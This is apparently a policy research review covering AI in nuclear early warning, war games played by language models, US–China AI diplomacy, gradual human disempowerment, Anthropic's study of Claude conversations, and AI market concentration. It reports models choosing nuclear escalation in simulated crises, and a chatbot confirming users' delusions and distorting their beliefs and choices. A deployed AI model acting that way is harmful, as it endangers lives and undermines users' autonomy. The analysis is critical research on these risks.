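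A more accurate early-warning system can be more dangerous if officers stop questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose an old system raises ten false alarms a year and officers have a one-in-1,000 chance of believing each. The yearly risk of acting on a false alarm is about 1%. A new system raises only one false alarm a year, but officers trust it more because it is rarely wrong, and they have a one-in-50 chance of believing that alarm. The yearly risk doubles to about 2%.

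Su and colleagues point out that developers also have few real nuclear crises on which to train or test such a system. Developers therefore cannot easily show that it would work in the situation a government bought it for.

Keeping a human in charge could reduce these dangers, provided the person has enough time and information to disagree with the machine. It would do little about vulnerable second-strike forces, because a fully informed leader might still order an early strike if the missiles were about to be lost.

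### Studying what governments keep secret

Governments have good reason for much of this secrecy. A navy will hide its ability to track a rival's submarines, because the rival would otherwise change its routes or equipment, and it will also hide any discovery that its own submarines are vulnerable. People who know whether submarines can be tracked generally cannot publish what they know, and outsiders cannot tell whether a government's silence means it has found a weakness or found nothing.

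Outside researchers can still do open-source technical analysis, using public information about satellite orbits, sensor ranges and road networks to work out what tracking would require. This yields conditional results, such as how far a truck could drive between two satellite passes, but it can't show whether a particular army can track the truck.

Researchers also study historical cases, usually decades after the events. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* refers to "Stalking the Secure Second Strike", in which the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that American intelligence was better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War than most outsiders had believed. Their history suggests that second-strike forces could be vulnerable even without modern AI. It also shows that such vulnerability does not always lead to war, although it covers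 only one rivalry, which ended peacefully.

### War games with people and language models

Researchers use war games to study decisions for which they have few or no real cases. Players act as leaders in a scenario and choose what to do, and the organisers record how the crisis develops. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly examined the declassified records of 26 games played by American officials and other strategic elites. He found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none.

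Language models make war games much cheaper to repeat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player was told that this was an accident.

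In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and in two of those cases an accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and this made the largest difference to GPT-5.2:

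| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Median peak escalation (all-out nuclear war = 1,000) | 175 | 900 |

A defence ministry that tested this model only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. This is the study's most useful result for policymakers, because it gives them a reason to test any model they might use for military advice under time pressure as well. The evidence that the deadline itself caused the change is weaker. Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story. Dividing the twenty-one games by model and scenario also leaves very few in each group.

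The games are much weaker evidence of how states would behave. Payne gave one country a risk-tolerant leader and, in some prompts, told the model that its opportunity might not come again. The models played to win, and no citizens' lives were at stake. Real leaders have advisers and allies, fear dying, and can telephone the other side. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

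He finds support in the games for several theories of strategy, including the idea that a side willing to escalate further gains leverage. That support is fairly weak, because the models had probably learned from Cold War books that teach the same theories and may only be reproducing their reasoning.

Payne describes an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that gave a US–China crisis scenario to both language models and national security experts. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Both findings are reasons for caution about using such models as advisers, but we cannot infer from them how often a human government would escalate.

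Payne did this work without secret records or any lab's approval, because the models were commercially available. He put his code and results online, so anyone can repeat the games or change the prompts. But he could not determine why GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games. He suspects the cause is the training in which people rate a model's answers, but only OpenAI has the details needed to check.

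### Research institutes and unofficial dialogues

SIPRI and RAND bring together people who would not normally share their evidence. For its 2018 report, RAND held workshops with nuclear security and AI specialists and people from government and industry. SIPRI's 2025 report drew on official statements, policy documents and academic writing, including Chinese sources that many Western officials cannot read. Germany's foreign ministry paid for the project.

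In a separate project with the UN's disarmament office, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink consulted more than 200 experts and held six private meetings with companies for *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025). Private meetings let people speak more openly, but readers cannot check what they said or whether the attendees were typical. The EU funded the project, and government grants can bias research much as company grants can.

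Experts from rival states also meet in unofficial dialogues, which diplomats often call Track 2. Participants include academics and retired officials, who can discuss ideas without committing their governments. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

Two of its participants published proposals in September 2026, which The Straits Times described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber-attack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI attacking those systems on its own, a military hotline, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the term for very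 different practices.

Such proposals are more precise than most official statements, but they rest on little public evidence. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, says researchers still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Institutes could write those scenarios without access to secrets and test them in war games.

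### From the 2024 statement to the 2026 dialogue

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first such statement on AI and nuclear arms. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that it was a political declaration with no legal force. A month later, an American defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

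The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of whole nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The three Western powers had already endorsed human control over nuclear decisions. That commitment still lets a state automate much of what comes before the final decision, so they may have objected to the resolution's wider scope.

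In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures, with no verification or enforcement. The channel could help if an AI agent broke into a military network by accident and its government needed to explain quickly, but it would not make either country's submarines safer. Trump said he did not want to open American AI to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, so the exchange of information will probably be limited.

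The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA found no such agreement in the written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same day, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable or any plan for arms-control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

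### Whether research influenced these steps

Unofficial expert talks may have contributed to the 2024 statement, but diplomats could also have produced it without help from researchers. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for five years, and in June 2024 experts from the five official nuclear powers had met online to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE reports that the first official US–China talks on AI, in May 2024, are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, so the idea could have reached the leaders through unofficial talks. However, France, Britain and the United States had submitted principles for nuclear-armed states to a UN treaty conference in 2022, and Washington had been pressing Beijing for nuclear talks for months.

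The September 2026 proposals are even weaker evidence of influence. The hotline Jiang proposed closely resembles the incident channel the presidents agreed to soon afterwards, but the experts published only about a week before the summit, and the governments had already agreed to a dialogue in May. Jiang and Sisson may have shared their ideas privately much earlier. The Straits Times reports that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue "helps inform official discussions", but gives no example of an official adopting one of its proposals. Neither government has endorsed them.

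The British Parliament has given the clearest sign that lawmakers have taken up the second-strike argument. In 2023, a House of Lords committee acknowledged that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Committees like this publish the evidence they receive, so readers can trace a claim to the expert who made it. However, they can only advise ministers, and the US–China promises still concern human control, not the vulnerability of the weapons themselves.

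## Gradual loss of human influence

There is little evidence on whether AI could slowly deprive people of influence over their own societies, because most of what researchers fear has not happened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions to use AI, each sensible by itself, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

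In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but machines make most of the important decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities. They distinguish both outcomes from the more familiar worry that a few people or companies will gain the power everyone else loses.

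### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Even a company whose owners care nothing for people must sell something people want and offer jobs they will take, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

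But an institution can need people without serving them. Slave plantations depended entirely on human labour, and states that need soldiers often conscript them. Dependence gives people power only if they can withhold what the institution needs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on people, but reply that this reliance limited how bad things could get, since systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This claim is weaker than their initial one, but it is enough to support their worst case.

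Oil-rich states are the closest thing to a real test. Political scientists call them rentier states when they live mainly on oil income and need little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments listen less when they depend less on their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, goes further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Those citizens lack political power more than money, which fits the milder outcome better.

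Norway is a counterexample, because it has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. It was already democratic when it found the oil, and it has continued to tax wages. Institutions that people built while they had leverage may therefore survive after they lose some of it. Today's democracies can reasonably hope for the same, but advanced AI might replace teachers, judges and soldiers, which oil never did in Norway.

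### How AI could reduce the need for people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually compete with people in nearly all mental work, which would leave them few jobs to move to. A company that checks every AI decision may lose to a faster rival. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, and so become easier to replace.

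The studies of young workers' jobs show little effect on total employment so far, but they can't settle a claim about much more capable systems. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages first rise because AI makes people more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, good wages today are poor evidence about wages in twenty years.

A better objection is that people could lose their wages but keep their economic power by owning shares in AI companies or taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because few aristocrats went hungry and future shareholders could use AI to choose their investments. It is more worrying that people who live only on dividends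 would depend on the state to protect their property, since they would have no job to help them recover if they lost it.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively than people do. A media company that profits from addictive posts could use AI to write and test thousands of them a day. Until now, a destructive ideology has needed living followers to spread it, which limited how much it could harm them. If AI systems produced and spread the ideology, it would no longer need those followers. People can use AI to filter what they read, and customers can leave a product that manipulates them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that societies take years to learn to recognise a new kind of manipulation, and AI may produce new kinds faster than that.

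### How losses could spread

A healthy part of society can correct an unhealthy one, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes.

They also argue that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and a government supports everyone by taxing AI companies. People would then depend on the government for income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. *Position* recommends passing an AI tax soon, before governments lose their incentive to do so. That might secure the payments, but it would not restore the leverage people had as taxpayers.

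*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human influence would begin with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It treats the political damage attributed to social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening, although researchers still dispute how much of it the algorithms caused.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises the most serious objection to this part of the argument by pointing out that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, sometimes before the technology arrives. The September 2026 calls to slow AI development are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken. Countries that give up the economic benefits of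 AI may fall behind those that do not, and a government with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. Resistance might fail in these ways, but they do not explain why it would fail nearly everywhere.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

The argument ends with people permanently losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits this into two conditions, that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back. Many populations have met only the first condition, under dictatorships that later fell.

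*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted online, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably did what they wanted might increase their control over events. It also questions why society could not deal with such problems as they emerge, and includes a guess that these risks are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

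Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could drift away from the public's interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. An AI might faithfully serve the ministry or company that uses it without serving the public. The drift could also weaken the elections, courts and protests that people would use to correct it.

Neither side can show how likely any of this is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. His figure can't be compared directly with the critique's because the critique only rates the risk relative to others, but both are personal judgments, and there is little data to correct either.

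### Maps, simulations and war games

Kilian proposes several methods for studying structural risks that researchers cannot yet observe. One is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. An arrow has a plus sign if more of the cause leads to more of the effect, or a minus sign if it leads to less. In Kilian's diagram, for example, disinformation reduces trust in the information people receive. When arrows form a circle and a change at any point comes back to strengthen itself, the loop is called reinforcing.

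Drawing such a map forces researchers to state every step, which can expose a gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of gradual loss of control, in which companies adopt AI widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic needs. A basic income would prevent the last step. But people living on it might still have no say in how society is run, so the flowchart covers poverty better than it covers loss of influence.

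Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, start from already documented effects, such as AI surveillance giving states more power over citizens, and trace how these could make a larger catastrophe more likely. This makes the first links in the causal chain easier to check, but tracing the chain does not show how strong each link is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that researchers often develop scenarios separately from estimates of their likelihood.

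Simulation can combine the two. Kilian recommends agent-based models, in which a researcher programs simplified citizens, companies and governments with rules for how they react to one another, and runs the program hundreds or thousands of times. He warns against including too many agents, because researchers learn little from an overly complicated model. They can also use the runs to create scenarios for war games.

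A simple model can show what the dispute with Jedlička depends on. Suppose people's influence over their government starts at 100, and AI alone would remove one point a year. In the first version, each point already lost makes further losses easier, adding 0.1 points to the next year's loss. The second version keeps this effect, but the public also reacts and wins back 0.15 points a year for each point it has lost.

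| Years | Points lost without a public reaction | Points lost with a public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 20 | 57 | 13 |

People lose nearly all their influence within about 25 years if they don't react, but the loss levels off at 20 points if they do. These numbers are invented, but the pattern shows the problem with waiting for data. After five years the two cases differ by less than two points, which a survey could easily miss. Historical research on how strongly people resisted earlier technologies might therefore reveal more than a few years of careful measurement.

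### Choosing an indicator

Kilian also proposes a structural risk index that governments could use much as companies use political risk ratings. It would cover how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces build it into their work, whether AI policy is improving, and how much people and organisations depend on AI. Experts would put each measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 100. He admits that this involves some subjective judgment and the use of proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what researchers want to know. A single combined score could also mislead, because a country with risk scores of 90 for dependence and 10 for policy would have the same average as one with 50 for both, even though a well-written policy may do nothing to reduce dependence.

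Kulveit and colleagues suggest narrower measures, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads resembles the measure of company decisions, though it covers only one company.

The claim about taxes is among the easiest to turn into a number. If governments listen to people partly because they need their taxes, researchers can track the share of public revenue that comes from taxing work. This should include payroll taxes but exclude income tax on dividends and other investment income. Consider an imaginary country today and two possible futures, in billions of dollars:

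| | Taxes on work | Taxes on AI profits | Other revenue | Total | Share from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 5 | 35 | 100 | 60% |
| AI boom | 60 | 50 | 40 | 150 | 40% |
| Job losses | 40 | 25 | 35 | 100 | 40% |

The share falls to 40% in both futures. In the boom, nobody has to lose a job or pay less tax, but the government has so much other income that it relies less on workers. This is close to the milder outcome, and unemployment figures would not show it. The share alone is not enough to distinguish a boom from mass job losses. It would also fall if a government cut income tax to win an election.

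Researchers would then need to test whether the share matters. They could compare countries over several decades to see whether governments that came to rely less on taxing work also became less responsive, for instance by adopting fewer of the policies that most voters supported. They should pre-register both measures. If responsiveness did not fall, this would count against the tax part of the argument but would not settle the whole argument, since governments would still have needed people as soldiers and officials.

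### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The largest empirical study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individual users, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four researchers work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. Two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

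They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or write a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill alone does not count, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered.

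A conversation rarely reveals a person's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Clio, the tool behind Anthropic's usage statistics. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation might be rated severe if the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if the user handed the AI many decisions in different parts of life.

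| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each of the two occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot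 with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The rates are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a generous standard when there are only four levels. Small errors also matter when something is rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Claude wrongly gave a severe rating to one ordinary conversation in 3,000, about 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who followed bad advice and never came back to mention it. They say the study gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates, and that other companies' chatbots may differ.

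The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. This may be because Claude or its users changed, or because different people were rating conversations. As Claude made fewer basic errors, for example, users would have complained about them less, and other problems would have made up more of the sample.

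Users gave higher than average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Labs use people's ratings to train their models, so a lab that simply maximised approval might make the problem worse. The finding also gives less reason to expect customers to abandon a product that manipulates them.

### Why the study does not test the societal claim

A society could lose its influence even if none of its members were disempowered in the sense that Sharma and colleagues use. A voter might understand a proposed law, know what she thinks of it and use Claude to write an accurate letter to her representative. Sharma and colleagues would not count her as disempowered. But if the government no longer needed her work, taxes or cooperation, it could ignore the letter.

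Conversely, chatbots could mislead millions of people about their relationships while governments remained as dependent on those people as before. Adding up individual cases therefore does not measure society's influence.

The sample also contains consumer conversations but no business traffic, where replacement would be most likely to appear, so it would not show a company handing its purchasing decisions to AI. Sharma and colleagues call the societal version more permanent and structural. They suggest it may be connected to the individual version because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflects the people's values. Testing this would require following such teams over time and comparing their decisions with those of people working without AI.

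### Why officials struggle to use this research

The harm may take decades, and ministers have more urgent problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments repeatedly rush to rescue collapsing industries while people's economic role shrinks unnoticed. The scenario isn't evidence, but budgets and elections do reward quick results.

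It is also unclear which department should act. A finance ministry knows where tax revenue comes from, a media regulator knows what people watch, and a defence ministry knows how many soldiers it could replace, but none of them is responsible for the combined effect, which is what the argument is about. Researchers have not agreed on an indicator or on a level that should cause concern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and does not specify whose influence counts or over which decisions.

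Officials also have good reason to be wary of speculation. Kulveit and colleagues themselves write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A minister who asked for money to address it would have to justify spending on an uncertain danger with no known remedy. This is a hard case in the wider dispute over whether to act on weak evidence.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined how much attention African governments pay to such risks. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, as well as national AI strategies. All the governments presented AI as a way to develop their economies. The dangers they discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses, and they rarely mentioned concentrated power or weaker democratic accountability. The sample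 is small, leaves out some documents because of language, and doesn't cover governments elsewhere. Iluobe and Selvan think that pressing needs such as health and electricity explain part of the pattern, but also that large technology companies influence what governments treat as a priority.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives policymakers research on how AI affects individuals. Its section on human autonomy mainly covers people's critical thinking, their trust in automated advice and their use of AI companions. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes the societal argument, has a link to government because one co-author, Nora Ammann, was working at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, when the paper appeared. Neither the report nor this link shows that a government has changed a policy because of the societal argument.

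Officials could still collect some of the evidence without accepting the theory. A finance ministry could publish the share of revenue that comes from taxing work, using records it already has. The British AI Economics Institute's planned work on how AI affects the division of income between workers and owners would provide a second indicator. Both figures would be useful for ordinary tax policy even if people never lose their influence.

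## Market concentration and civil-society research

A few companies could come to control the AI that most of the economy depends on, even if each wins its customers fairly. This concentration is easier to study than a gradual loss of human influence, because prices, market shares and contracts already exist. But companies keep many contracts secret, so civil-society researchers have to work from public records. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was able to order five companies to hand over internal documents.

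### Why AI may concentrate markets

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. The main reason is that a model costs a great deal to train but very little to run for one more customer.

Suppose it costs $5 a year to serve each customer, and a lab has to recover the cost of training within a year:

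| Customers | Cost per customer if training costs $1 billion | Cost per customer if training costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $105 | $1,005 |
| 100 million | $15 | $105 |
| 1 billion | $6 | $15 |

If training costs $1 billion a year and serving each customer costs $5, a newcomer with 10 million customers must charge each of them $105 a year to break even, while a rival with 100 million can charge $15. To match that price, the newcomer would have to lose $900 million a year.

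The last column matters because frontier models keep getting more expensive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing for these models has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, training costs rise from $1 billion to $10 billion in about two years, and a lab then needs ten times as many customers to keep its cost per customer the same. Some of them can come from new industries, since the same model can check code and plan holidays.

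Newcomers also need chips and data that established companies control. Nvidia supplied about 98% of the graphics chips in data centres, according to a 2024 estimate in the same paper, and many developers rent chips from the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Large technology companies own huge collections of emails, searches and videos, while much of the open web is becoming closed to data collection. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking the software OpenAI uses to collect text.

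Established companies also have an advantage in distribution. Microsoft can add an AI assistant to office software that people already use, and Google can put AI answers above its search results. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI.

The cloud companies have also invested in labs that compete with their own AI teams. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's computers. If the computing costs $2 billion to provide, the investor makes a $1 billion profit, so it has effectively paid $3 billion for its stake. It also gains a large customer that rival cloud companies cannot easily win.

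Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new companies and regulating the producers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and access. They also acknowledge a trade-off with safety. A lab without close rivals has less reason to rush a model out, so breaking up a dominant lab might lower prices but intensify the race between developers.

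### Evidence of competition

In September 2023 the two economists described OpenAI as having a clear technical lead. By November 2024 they instead found "fierce competition", with 16 labs offering models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of the two highest-ranked models, users preferred the leader's answers only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, so a newcomer could catch up if it had enough money.

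The top-ranked AI model still changes often. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place in early September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of both by the end of the month. Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its best open-weight model, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. That gap is considerable, but many businesses do not need the best model for routine tasks such as sorting invoices.

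Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 the leading labs barely covered the cost of running their models, and Myers West (2026) says in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that AI companies are still subsidising their prices. These low prices could be the result of ordinary competition, or the companies could be accepting losses now in the hope of charging more once their rivals give up. Customers benefit today in either case. A regulator would need to know the labs' costs to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic's recent sale of shares may help because listed companies must publish audited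 accounts.

Some parts of the industry are also less competitive than others. Labs can compete fiercely for customers while all depending on Nvidia's chips and three cloud companies. When the lead passes between OpenAI and Anthropic, it shows that the two are rivals, but not that a company without billions of dollars could join them.

Some analysts see no need for a tougher approach. In its *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejects the idea that AI makes competition law more important than ever. It points out that the Justice Department has used existing law against companies accused of fixing prices with algorithms, and that AI could make cartels easier to detect. This is a good argument against rushing to write new laws on collusion, but it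 does not address natural monopoly, where a company with much lower costs than its rivals can dominate a market without colluding.

### The AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has argued against large technology companies more persistently than almost anyone. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it in 2017, while they worked at Microsoft and Google. Its current directors are Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who wrote the 2026 testimony.

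AI Now mostly uses public sources, such as company announcements, financial reports, journalism and academic papers. In 2023 it published *Computational Power and AI*, a study by Vipra and Myers West of who makes, owns and rents out AI chips. Korinek and Vipra later praised the study's description of that market as rigorous, but this praise is not independent because Vipra co-wrote the study.

The AI Now Institute also submits its work to officials while they are considering a question. Its *Policy Brief* page lists comments on computing power in June 2023, Senate testimony on algorithms and competition that December, and a joint submission to the European Commission's consultation on generative AI in March 2024. Each used an existing procedure, so officials were expecting evidence.

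Kak and Myers West had both advised the FTC on AI under its chair, Lina Khan, and had returned to AI Now before the agency began its study of AI partnerships in January 2024. Their time at the FTC probably taught them what evidence a competition authority can use. It also gives sceptics reason to ask whether the agency and its critics in civil society were independent of each other. Myers West mentions her FTC role in the first paragraph of her testimony, so senators could take it into account.

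### What only the FTC could see

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency used a power that lets it demand documents and written answers even when it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. The report usefully separates what was already public from what staff learned from these documents:

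| Subject | What outsiders could already find | What the FTC's documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending | The labs had promised to spend billions with their investors | One investor listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership |
| Release of models | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | At least one lab could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud |
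| Use of the labs' technology | Microsoft's chief executive said it could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared | At least one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's output |
| Business information | Little | One investor saw its partner's weekly revenue trends |
| Access for others | Developers complained of waiting months for chips | One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups |

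Press reports put the investments at $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google, so critics could already work out some of the circular spending. But at least one company had said publicly that it decided on its investment separately from the cloud contract, and outsiders had no way to disprove this. The documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

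The report still omits much of the evidence. Staff removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company wrote a document. Staff did not accuse anyone of illegal conduct, and said they would need evidence from other companies to judge the effect on competition. The work was also slow. The agency sent its orders in January 2024, received information until September, and published the report the following January.

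By June 2026 Microsoft was no longer OpenAI's only supplier. Myers West lists large contracts between OpenAI and Oracle, Amazon and Google. These contracts weaken the worry that OpenAI could not leave Microsoft, although few other labs could have negotiated such deals.

Politics affected how officials received the report. Khan described the dangers more firmly than her staff had. According to the FTC, she said that such partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and reveal sensitive information. On 17 January, Ferguson (2025) supported the report only in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak. A few days later a new president took office and made Ferguson chair, so Khan, the report's most committed supporter, no longer ran the agency that could follow it up.

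### Testimony to the Senate in 2026

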